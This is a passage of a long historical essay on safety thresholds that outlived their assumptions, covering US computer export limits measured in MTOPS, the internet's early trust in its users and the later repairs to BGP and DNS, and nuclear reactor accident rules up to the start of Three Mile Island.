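Part of the difference arose because the limit was catching up. Even after the first increase, to 1,500, it was only about a third of the Stanford study's floor.

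Officials also began to compare the limit with larger machines. The July 1999 limit roughly matched a server with eight Pentium processors, which GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists at 1,750 MTOPS each. The 2002 limit matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at about 6,500 MTOPS each. The newer server had four times as many processors, each with nearly four times the rating, which together account for the fifteenfold rise in the limit. If officials had still used an eight-processor server for comparison, the faster processors would have justified a limit of about 46,000 MTOPS.

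### Why the measure stopped working

A limit on individual computers works only if the buyer needs a single powerful one. By the late 1990s engineers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster, which divides a problem into parts and works on them at the same time. In August 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000. Twenty computers with one such processor each would in theory total about 70,000 MTOPS, and a company could export all of them without a licence.

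GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had already built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 from parts anyone could buy. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost, and some of the software was free on the internet. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had its own cluster. Two studies had already warned the government. A classified study predicted in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously weaken the controls by the turn of the century, and the Stanford study pointed to clustering a year later.

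Ratings also became a poor guide to how much work a computer could do. A processor often has to wait for data from memory or other processors, for a time that depends on the connections between them. The MTOPS formula left out these waits, so two computers with the same rating could perform quite differently. In December 1997, experts from government, industry and universities still thought MTOPS adequate for a single processor, although they found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. By 2000, the government and industry experts GAO consulted called MTOPS outdated.

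The 70,000 figure for clusters is rough because of the same weakness. Adding up the ratings leaves out the time that computers in a cluster spend sharing out work and exchanging results. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, thought clusters of commercial parts performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers.

The Commerce Department's technical advisers considered basing the limit on the number of processors instead of performance. Officials would not have needed to set a new limit each time processors got faster, but engineers disagreed about what counted as a processor. None of the three replacements the advisers examined would have solved the problem of clusters.

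### One company in ten

When President George W. Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, his report to Congress said that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available early that year, and named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten and found that, as of May, only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because they saw little software or demand for such a powerful server.

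The forecast came from the computer industry. A coalition of computer companies, co-chaired by a Unisys executive, had asked for a higher limit in August 2001. Commerce made no formal study of foreign supply, and senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for one. The Clinton administration had also relied on industry forecasts. It chose a limit of 28,000 in August 2000 because it expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year.

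GAO also complained that the 2001 report said little about military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs. Earlier that year, the Energy Department had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers.

Commerce insisted its review had been thorough. It conceded that the market for these servers had grown more slowly than expected, but said mass-produced processors and easy clustering mattered more. It also quoted GAO's own finding from 2000 that clusters had made the controls ineffective. The State Department accepted that the President's report had gaps but thought its conclusion was right. Most weapons design work could run on uncontrolled computers, though sometimes a little more slowly, and the American nuclear laboratories were moving to clusters.

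A Defense Department study of October 2001 found that clusters of linked computers did not match the overall performance of the single machines that American companies sold. It concluded that clusters did not justify removing export controls from all classes of fast computer. The department's science office thought countries of concern could already build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), but its intelligence agency thought they still faced serious obstacles. GAO added that clusters were slower and harder to run, and that a higher limit would let foreign buyers avoid these problems by buying single machines.

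State was probably right about nuclear weapons design, since American laboratories were choosing clusters for the same work. Defense had a better case for problems that engineers cannot divide into parts, and for battlefield systems that need an immediate answer. A limit could still delay those tasks and make them more expensive. But neither department's argument justifies a limit of 190,000 rather than 85,000 or 500,000.

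### Updating the number and re-examining it

According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By late 1999 a single Pentium III had nearly twice that rating. A hostile country that could design such an aircraft was no less of a threat than before, but the computing power needed to design one was on sale everywhere.

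Longer encryption keys restore protection when attackers get faster computers, but raising the limit on exported computers does not. Officials who raise it are only conceding that they can no longer control another range of machines. That may be sensible, but they then need to ask whether anything worth controlling remains above the new limit. The same question arises for the training-compute thresholds in recent AI laws.

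Officials needed little more than a list of the processors due in the next six months to update the limit. They mostly did not re-examine it, which would have meant returning to the Stanford study's three conditions and finding out which military tasks still needed a controlled computer and who could carry them out. GAO noted in 1999 that officials had based the new limits on what was widely available, while accepting that computers below those limits had important military uses. The President's report of August 2000 discussed only 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit.

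According to IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*, the Clinton administration concluded in January 2001 that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware". But the 1997 law still required controls based on MTOPS, so the administration tripled the limit and advised its successor to seek repeal. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal. Some defenders of MTOPS argued that an imperfect common measure was better than none.

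Officials replaced the unit before they settled that question. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a panel of government and industry experts agreed in 2004 on a simpler formula called adjusted peak performance. It counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits and expresses the result in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted it in December 2005, and President Bush followed in February 2006.

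The new rating still measures theoretical peak performance, and a limit on individual computers, whatever its unit, cannot stop a buyer from linking several that fall below it. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President had again not fully addressed the three matters the law required.

### Three dates for MTOPS

The individual limits soon became outdated, but officials replaced them fairly quickly. If the Stanford forecast was right, computers beyond official control passed the 7,000 limit by 1997, about two years before the government raised it.

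The unit, MTOPS, lasted much longer. Commerce adopted it in 1991, assuming that dangerous work needed one powerful computer and that a theoretical rating could identify that computer. That assumption had failed by May 1999, when Commerce's advisory committee reported clusters of linked computers rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the civilian limit for tier 3 at the time. The government raised the limit five more times before it changed the unit in February 2006, nearly seven years after the report. The new unit changed only how officials rated a computer. They were still licensing computers one at a time in 2006, so the rules still had not caught up with clusters.

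## Internet standards that trusted the network's users

The internet's early standards depended on who was using the network, and they stayed the same as the users changed. They had no numerical threshold like the limits on key length and computer speed, which failed because the numbers stopped matching the danger.

A trust boundary separates the people and machines whose claims a system accepts without checking from those whose claims it checks. An office with a locked front door and open filing cabinets has its boundary at the door. The early internet's boundary ran around the whole network, which connected universities, military sites and a few contractors. An administrator who saw odd traffic from another site could usually phone the person responsible.

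### What the designers wanted

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, paid for the design of the internet's basic protocols. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) describes the designers' goals. Their main goal was to connect existing networks. They ranked seven other goals by importance. The first was to keep communication going when parts of the network failed. The next five were for the internet to support several kinds of service, work over many kinds of network, let separate organisations manage their own parts, be cheap, and be easy to join. The last was to account for who used what.

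In 2013 Clark added comments to the paper and noticed that his list did not contain the word "security". He found this odd and could no longer reconstruct what he and his colleagues had been thinking. They had designed the network for military use, yet the paper's discussion of failures contains no hint that someone might cause one on purpose. When Clark drew up goals for a new internet around 2008, he put security first.

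The first goal also determined where the designers placed trust. In some older networks, the switching machines in the middle kept track of each conversation, so a conversation could be lost if one of them failed. The internet's designers kept this information in the two communicating computers, called hosts, so that a conversation would survive anything except the loss of a host. The machines in the middle, now called routers, only had to forward packets of data.

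This made the network robust, but routers had no records they could use to catch a host that misbehaved. Clark wrote that the designers tolerated the problem because the first experiments involved "a limited number of host implementations which could be controlled". By 1988 the network had grown and that was no longer true. He reported that badly written host software had occasionally caused serious trouble.

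### Why routing and naming accepted unproven claims

The internet consists of many separately run networks. Each has its own addresses and must get routes to all other addresses from neighbouring networks. Since 1989 networks have exchanged these routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).

Suppose a university holds a block of addresses. Its router tells neighbouring networks that it can deliver traffic for that block. Each neighbour adds its own identifying number to the message and passes it on, so a distant network receives a list of the networks its traffic would cross. A network that receives several routes to the same block chooses one, often based on its contracts and the length of the list. When blocks overlap, routers follow the claim to the smallest one, so they choose a claim to a few hundred addresses over a claim to the larger block that contains them.

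The original protocol has no way to verify that the university holds those addresses or that the networks on the list form a path. A router passes on false claims as well as true ones unless an operator has set up a filter. Clark wrote in 1988 that networks under different management exchanged routing tables without completely trusting each other. They could restrict what they accepted only by setting tables by hand, which he called error-prone.

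The Domain Name System (DNS), introduced in 1983, has a similar weakness. It translates memorable names into numerical addresses. To find the address of a bank's website, a customer's computer queries a resolver, often run by the customer's internet provider. The resolver queries the servers responsible for .com, which refer it to the bank's own server. The resolver accepts a reply that answers the right question, appears to come from the right address and repeats a 16-bit number from the query. It then stores the answer and sends it to other customers who look up the same name.

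A DNS resolver cannot verify who wrote a reply from its source address and 16-bit ID number. Rescorla and Korver (2003) point out in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* that the basic internet protocol does not authenticate a sender's address, so an attacker can write in any address. The ID number has only 65,536 possible values, and its main purpose was to match replies to questions. If a forged reply with the right number arrives before the real one, the resolver accepts it and gives the false answer to other users who ask the same question.

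### The Orange Book

Another part of the Defense Department took security very seriously in the same years. It published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover, in 1983 and revised it in 1985. The National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, tested commercial products against the criteria and assigned each a security class.

| Class | Main requirement |
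|---|---|
| D | None; the product failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users log in and can control access to their files |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces rules based on the labels |
| B2 | The designers follow a formal security model and search for hidden ways to leak data |
| B3 | The security-critical part is small enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
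| A1 | The designers also use formal methods to verify the design |

The criteria suited a government office that kept secret and top-secret files on one large shared computer. The users had security clearances, and an administrator created their accounts and read the logs. The office mainly feared that someone with a secret clearance would see top-secret files. Systems rated B1 or higher stopped users from reading data above their clearance. They also stopped programs from copying data into less secret files, which protected the office even if a user unknowingly ran a malicious program.

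The Orange Book placed much less trust in users and software than the internet's designers did. Within the computer, it trusted only the small part of the system that enforced the security rules. But it assumed that somebody controlled everything outside the computer, including the building, the terminals and the list of users.

Evaluations often took two years or more, and a rating applied only to a particular version on particular hardware. Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating in July 1995, two months after Microsoft had released the next version. The evaluators had tested it without a network connection, so the rating did not apply once a buyer connected the machine to a network.

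The larger problem was that the criteria did not fit networked personal computers, and faster evaluations would not have changed that. The owner of a personal computer was often its administrator, had no clearance and installed whatever software looked useful. Once the computer joined a network, it exchanged data with machines that other people controlled. A secrecy label protects a file only if the machine that receives the file enforces the label. In 1987 the centre published guidance on applying the criteria to networks, but it mostly treated a network as one system with one sponsor who set the security policy, and the internet had no such sponsor. The department cancelled the Orange Book in 2002, after governments had agreed on a more flexible international scheme.

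### A worm, two routing errors and a flaw in DNS

On 2 November 1988, a few months after Clark's paper appeared, Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It exploited programming errors, guessed weak passwords, and used administrators' lists of other machines whose users could log in without a password. Morris apparently did not mean to do damage, but the worm kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too busy running it to do anything else. It is usually estimated to have reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet.

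Morris was a member of the trusted community, with a legitimate account at a respected university, so a stricter rule about which institutions could join would not have kept him out. The worm also disrupted the informal contacts that administrators relied on. Many disconnected their machines to protect them, and then could not receive the emails explaining how to stop the worm. Within weeks DARPA founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses and give administrators one place to report attacks and get advice, though CERT could not make hosts prove their identity.

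The first major routing failure came later and was an accident. On 25 April 1997, a router at a small American provider announced itself as the source of routes to much of the internet, divided into small blocks of addresses. Other routers preferred these routes because the blocks were small, and sent the provider far more traffic than it could deliver. The false routes kept circulating for hours, even after the operators disconnected the router.

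Eleven years later Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom announced a route to a small range of YouTube's addresses, intending to discard its own users' traffic to the site. The announcement leaked to a larger provider in Hong Kong, which passed it on, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

Trusting a network operator means trusting its competence as well as its motives. After several major routing leaks between 2010 and 2019, many people suspected China Telecom of deliberately diverting traffic. The company joined an industry programme for safer routing in late 2020, and no major leak involving a Chinese telecoms company has followed. In *China Rolls out the ROAs*, the network-monitoring company Kentik infers that many of the earlier leaks probably came from poor safeguards. The record fits that explanation, although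 a deliberate attacker might also have stopped once people were watching.

The DNS flaw of 2008 allowed a faster version of a known attack. Engineers had long understood that someone could forge a reply by guessing the 16-bit number. They were somewhat reassured because a resolver stored the real answer after a failed attempt, so the attacker had to wait before trying again. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. He told the main software makers privately, and they released fixes together in July 2008. The fixes gave forgers a second number to guess, which made an attack thousands of times harder, but resolvers still had no way to tell who had written an answer.

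### The standards body's own threat model

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write the internet's standards, publishes them in a numbered series called RFCs. It required every RFC to discuss security, but Rescorla and Korver admit in RFC 3552, their 2003 guidelines, that those discussions were often weak. It took years to agree on better guidance. Atkinson (1997) edited a first attempt, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, after a workshop that year. Rescorla and Korver (1999) then started a new draft under the same title, which the IETF published as RFC 3552 almost four years later.

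RFC 3552 tells designers to assume that an attacker has nearly complete control of the network between two computers. The attacker can read every packet, remove or change it without detection, and insert forgeries that seem to come from a trusted machine. This reverses the early assumption that the network's users could be trusted. Designers can no longer rely on the network to identify senders correctly, so the two computers have to protect their messages themselves, usually with encryption.

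Rescorla and Korver also assumed that neither end of a conversation had been compromised. They must have known that such compromises were not rare, since the Morris worm had taken over thousands of hosts fifteen years earlier. They left them out of the general model because protecting a conversation is extraordinarily difficult once an attacker controls one end, though they still told designers that a good protocol could limit the damage. They made the assumption to limit the problem they were working on, but later engineers sometimes treated it as a fact about real networks.

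In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much internet traffic intelligence agencies were collecting. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), published the following May as RFC 7258, recorded the IETF's agreement that its standards should make mass surveillance much more expensive or impossible where they could. It defines an attack as behaviour that defeats the intentions of the people communicating, without their agreement. The motive makes no difference, because a spy agency, an advertiser and a criminal can all use the same methods, and a protocol cannot block one while admitting another.

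RFC 3552 already assumed an attacker who could read everything on a connection. RFC 7258 considered attackers who watch millions of connections. They can learn a great deal from who contacts whom, when, and how much they send, even if encryption hides the words. The IETF's existing standards mostly left this information exposed. RFC 7258 also warned that techniques available only to very rich attackers become more widely accessible as technology advances. With export-grade encryption, which was deliberately weakened, American officials had bet that the techniques for breaking it would stay out of most attackers' reach.

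By 2020 encryption protected most traffic on many networks, and attackers had turned to other targets. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, called a threat model limited to communications "outdated". They cited millions of home modems that attackers had taken over, applications that spy on their users, and companies that hold everyone's messages on their servers. In each case encryption may protect the data in transit, but the machine that receives it then misuses or loses it. They proposed that designers also prepare for endpoints that are compromised, malicious or serving someone else's interests, chiefly by giving each endpoint less information.

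Lazanski (2023), in *A User-Focused Internet Threat Model*, questioned the same assumption for a different reason, arguing that the IETF had changed the internet's architecture with little thought for people defending against malware and ransomware. Greater encryption can also hide an attack from a company's security staff. The two proposals could conflict, since a tool that inspects traffic for malware can also spy on the user. The IETF has not settled the matter, and a proposal to add dishonest endpoints to the 2003 guidelines, the IETF's *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, expired.

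### Repairing routing and naming

Engineers designed ways to check claims in both systems. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let the owner of a domain sign its records. The operator of the level above confirms the owner's key, so the operator of .com confirms a bank's key and the operator of the root confirms the key for .com. A resolver that follows this chain can reject forged answers.

For routing, the holder of an address block publishes a signed authorization naming the network that may announce it. In route-origin validation, other networks check announcements against these authorizations and drop any that conflict. Networks using it would have dropped the Pakistani announcement if YouTube had authorized only its own network.

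Each repair needs some people to sign and others to check. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, gives DNSSEC figures for 2025 in *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) and routing figures for February 2026 in *Routing security in APAC* (2026).

| Repair | Signed | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | 7% of domains | 36% of users |
| Route-origin validation (IPv4) | 60.3% of routes | 26.6% of measurement points |

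The DNSSEC columns count different things. The 36% is the share of people whose resolvers check signatures, which *Some DNSSEC Measurements* (Huston, 2025) considers the best measure of the effect on users. CircleID argues that the 7% is the right figure for how many domains have adopted DNSSEC, because checking usually depends on which resolver an internet provider has chosen.

The first adopters gain little because the benefit of signing or checking claims is proportional to how many others do the opposite task. If a fraction *s* of claims carry signatures and a fraction *c* of recipients check them, and the two are independent, signatures protect *s* × *c* of all pairings between a claim and a recipient. That is 1% when both fractions are 10%, and 25% when both are 50%. On the figures above, DNSSEC protects about 2.5% of the possible pairings of a domain with a user, and route-origin validation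 about 16%.

This calculation counts all networks equally, which understates the progress in routing. Large carriers that drop a false route also protect the customers behind them, so a few dozen large companies can provide much of the protection. Kentik finds that routes that conflict with an authorization rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many major networks reject them.

But they cannot do all of it, and smaller networks have reasons to wait. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Information Asymmetry and Deployment Gaps in RPKI-based Route Origin Validation*, counted 6,802 conflicting IPv4 routes early in the year, up from 4,211 in April 2024. They cite research finding that over 96% of such conflicts come from mistakes in the authorizations. At that rate, fewer than 300 of the 6,802 could be real hijackings or errors in the announcements. An operator who drops them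 all will mostly cut off legitimate networks, and a small provider with only one connection to the internet may leave its customers unable to reach them. Those customers will complain at once, but they are unlikely to notice an attack the filter prevented.

In routing, signing is easier than checking signatures. APNIC describes signing as low in risk and well supported by tools, although Kentik recounts that a mistake in North Korea's authorizations cut the whole country off from the internet. Signing is the harder step in DNSSEC, because the owner of a domain may have to copy keys between several companies' websites, and an error can make the domain disappear for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. In both systems, progress is slower on the step that requires thousands of separate organisations to each risk an outage mainly for other people's benefit.

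The quickest progress has come where one organisation could act for many, or pay them to act. Financial incentives apparently helped bring DNSSEC to about 60% of Dutch .nl domains by 2023, according to CircleID (2023). China's national registry began publishing authorizations for the country's main providers in April 2026, and by July Kentik reported that coverage of Chinese routes had risen from 4% to 81%, so February's worldwide figure is already too low. Software already handles the exchange of keys in several national registries. It could do the same for .com, which has 159.4 million domains, but APNIC notes that this needs approval from ICANN, which coordinates domain names.

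Encryption on the web spread much faster, which supports the same explanation. Every common browser already checked website certificates, so a site that got one could protect its visitors immediately, whatever other sites did. This success also weakened the case for the other repairs. If a forged DNS answer sends a bank's customer to an impostor's server, the browser should warn that the server lacks the bank's certificate. This protection is incomplete because certificate issuers often check who controls a domain using the same routes and DNS answers that an attacker may have forged. Certificate transparency, a system of public logs, can help expose certificates issued by mistake.

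Even full adoption of route-origin validation would leave a gap, because it checks which network a route starts from but not whether the rest of the path is true. A newer kind of record lets a network list its authorized providers, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) finds that only about 0.5% of networks have published one. Routers also still accept routes that have no authorization. James Bensley, writing on the mailing list of the network operators' group NANOG (2026), thought that rejecting these routes would require coverage above 95%, and that this was years away.

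### Forgotten or traded away?

Clark had not forgotten about security when he published his list, though the list and his later surprise that the word was missing seem to confirm the common story that the internet's designers did. The year before, he had co-written a well-known paper on computer security, which argued that businesses needed protection against improper changes to their data more than they needed the military's rules on secrecy. He seems not to have regarded security as a job for the network.

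The rival view is that the designers knowingly gave up security so that the network could grow. Several of their goals support this view. Proving identity would have required someone to issue and revoke credentials, which fits badly with the goals of separate management and easy connection. An internet that admitted only machines evaluated under the Orange Book would also have stayed very small.

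Designers who knowingly make a trade-off usually leave some record of it, and Clark clearly describes one from the 1970s. The Internet's designers considered variable-length addresses, which would have left more room for growth, but rejected them because the routers of the time would have struggled to process them quickly enough. He records no similar decision to sacrifice security. He says that he and his colleagues saw the problem of misbehaving hosts coming but had "no view as to how to think about it".

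The evidence better supports a third account, in which the designers accepted a known weakness because they could control the few machines involved. This was reasonable for a small research network. They did not consider what the weakness would mean for uses such as online banking, because they were not planning for them. As the network grew, nobody had both the responsibility and the authority to reopen the decision. The "traded for growth" view is more accurate about the later years, when network operators and companies knew of the weaknesses but kept connecting new customers.

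### Three dates for the trusted network

When the internet's designers first proposed its protocols, around 1973, they assumed that hosts on the network could be trusted. That assumption had failed by November 1988, when Morris released his worm. In July 2003, almost fifteen years later, the IETF told designers to expect a hostile network.

BGP appeared in June 1989, seven months after the worm, so its designers had less excuse. But the worm had shown that hosts could misbehave, and until the error of April 1997 it was still defensible to trust the much smaller group of people who ran whole networks. The IETF published its standard for route-origin validation in January 2013, but nobody was obliged to use it. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that authorizations first covered a majority of IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024. Most of the internet still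 did not check those authorizations in 2026, so by that measure the rule had not changed there.

How long DNS took to secure depends on what counts as failure. Its designers trusted unsigned answers in 1983, and Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* records that the root was first signed in 2010. That was only two years after Kaminsky's discovery. But the IETF had published a first version of DNSSEC in January 1997, so its engineers had known for at least thirteen years that resolvers needed a way to check answers.

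## Reactor rules built on a list of accidents

Unlike the internet's designers, who hardly considered attackers, the regulators of the first nuclear reactors planned for disaster from the start. They had trouble deciding how severe an accident to plan for, since an engineer can always think of a worse one.

At first they relied on distance. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, set up a committee of outside experts under the physicist Edward Teller. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, gives the committee's formula for the empty zone around a reactor:

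radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts).

A 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, where the government made plutonium, needed five miles of empty land in every direction. By the same formula, a large power reactor of the late 1960s, which produced about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would have needed more than 17 miles, or over 900 square miles in total. But utilities wanted to build near the cities that would buy their electricity.

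Builders instead enclosed the reactor in a containment building, a strong and nearly airtight shell. Regulators then asked whether the plant could protect the public in the worst accident they thought plausible, which they called the maximum credible accident. Its successor is the design-basis accident, which the rules require a reactor to withstand. Bartel explains that the list included losing the outside electricity supply but not a meteor strike, which was possible but not "credible". The accident that most influenced the design of water-cooled reactors was a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water.

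### One broken pipe and one failed part

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split atoms are still decaying. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 7% of full power, or about 200 megawatts in a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. That is enough to melt the fuel if the cooling water is lost. Plants therefore have an emergency core cooling system, a set of tanks and pumps that refills the reactor with water when the normal supply fails.

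To test a design on paper, engineers assume that the pipe breaks. The plant must survive the accident even if any one component also fails, a requirement that Johnson's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* calls the single failure criterion. If one pump can supply enough water, the designer must install two, in case one does not start. If both pumps draw power from the same cable, the designer must add a second cable. Engineers check each part of the safety systems this way, using pessimistic values for anything they are unsure of.

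This method lets a regulator check the work and doesn't require an estimate of how often large pipes break, which nobody knew in 1960. But it mainly guards against one equipment fault at a time. It protects much less against a fire that burns through both cables, or an operator who turns off both pumps.

### Larger reactors in similar containments

American reactors grew quickly in the 1960s, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) own history. In 1963 General Electric (GE) offered to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. GE expected to lose money on the plant but hoped it would attract other customers, and it did. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had approved construction of 38 larger reactors, most of them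 between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. When manufacturers began designing plants of that size, nobody had operated one much above 200 megawatts.

Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. Each person therefore had nearly five times as much to review, and the plants were also more complicated.

Decay heat grows in proportion to a reactor's power, but manufacturers did not enlarge their containment buildings to match. For the smaller reactors, experts had been confident that the building would hold even if molten fuel burned through the steel vessel around the core. The AEC's 1962 siting rule relied on this, telling applicants to assume that the core had melted but that the containment leaked no faster than it would in a test.

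In 1966 the AEC's advisers were reviewing two large plants, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. They realised that if the core of such a large reactor melted, it might breach the containment too. Someone joked that it would keep going until it reached China, and engineers began calling the problem the China syndrome.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the advisers disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted stronger containments and safety systems that worked in different ways. GE wanted to install so much emergency cooling that a meltdown would no longer be credible. Clifford Beck, an AEC official, replied that GE undervalued independent lines of defence that differed in kind. In 1967, a task force led by William Ergen, a reactor safety expert, sided with the industry.

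The AEC's draft design rules changed accordingly. The 1965 draft required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin", and it applied the single-failure criterion to more systems, including those that supplied electricity and cooled the core. Regulators had found that the containment, the last barrier, might fail, and they responded mainly by relying more on the barrier before it. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that experts could no longer defend reactors by saying that even the worst accident would do no harm outside the plant. They had to argue instead that such an accident could do great harm but was too unlikely to worry about.

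There was little evidence that emergency cooling would work. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho let the water escape through a break in a small, electrically heated model reactor, then turned on its emergency supply. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it ran out through the break. The model core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a real reactor, so the test did not prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep it quiet, even from its oversight committee in Congress, and rushed out interim rules in June 1971. Public hearings on those rules later took 135 days.

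### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

Once safety depended on a meltdown being unlikely, regulators needed to know how unlikely it was. They had tried to estimate this before. Wellock describes two estimates from the mid-1960s, both of which the AEC's staff considered useless. One suggested that a major accident might happen as often as once in 500 years of reactor operation, or two a year among 1,000 reactors. The other put the chance at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year.

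GE later claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when it needed to was less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called this "nonsense". E. P. Epler, a consultant, thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts. Reactors needed them about once a year, so at Epler's rate a fleet of 1,000 would have about one failure a year.

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to make a better estimate, and it hoped his work would also bring good publicity. Its 1957 study of a worst-case accident had predicted 3,400 deaths, and an unpublished update had raised the figure to perhaps 45,000. Neither study gave a convincing probability for such an accident, so opponents of nuclear power could quote the death tolls alone. Rasmussen's work became the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. It took 60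 people three years and cost about $4 million.

The study combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and splits at each safety system the plant then needs, with one branch for success and one for failure. Analysts multiply the probabilities along a path to find how likely the outcome at its end is. A fault tree starts with a system failure and works back to the faults that could have caused it. If the failure requires two independent faults, analysts multiply their probabilities. If either fault is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when both are small.

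Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps and needs only one. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts, so if the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But an operator switches the system off by mistake once in 1,000 attempts. The system then fails about 11 times in 10,000, and ten of those failures come from the operator. Adding a third pump would only reduce the total to about ten.

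Suppose that small leaks occur once in 1,000 years of operation and large pipe breaks once in 10,000. If this cooling system has to handle both, small leaks cause ten times as many meltdowns as large breaks. A large break combined with two failed pumps, the kind of case that gets most attention under the old method, accounts for less than 1% of the meltdowns.

These numbers are invented, but the study found a similar pattern in real plants. The large pipe break mattered less than people had thought, while small leaks, human error and single events that disabled several safeguards mattered more. The study's August 1974 draft put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 for each year a reactor operated, about 60 times higher than the one in a million that many experts had assumed. With the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, that meant one meltdown every 170 years on average. The study also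 concluded that most meltdowns would do much less harm than earlier reports had suggested.

### The dispute over uncertainty

The executive summary emphasised the reassuring half of these results. It said that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 reactors to kill large numbers of people. It put the uncertainty in its nuclear probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. But while people had long records of air crashes and hurricanes, they had none of meltdowns in commercial reactors like these.

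At Congressman Morris Udall's request, the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Hal Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's methods but said that its error ranges were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of estimating how often one event would disable several systems. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he had no reason to think the study had overestimated or underestimated the risk, only that its authors were too sure of their estimate.

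They also doubted that fires contributed as little as the study claimed. In March 1975, a technician checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that engineers had counted as independent.

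The study had defenders. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, argued that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high. But it agreed with critics that the study understated the uncertainty, and argued that the error ranges were too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the commission as saying that it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. That judgment was reasonable, but the NRC had been slow to act on the finding about small leaks, which did not depend on the exact figure. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's researchers and regulators were giving too little attention to small leaks and human error.

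### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. These generators removed heat from the reactor's own cooling water. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had apparently left the valves between them and the generators closed. The temperature and pressure of the reactor's cooling water rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and within seconds the reactor shut down, as its designers intended.

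The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel showed only whether the panel had sent the signal to close the valve, but it seemed to show that the valve had closed.

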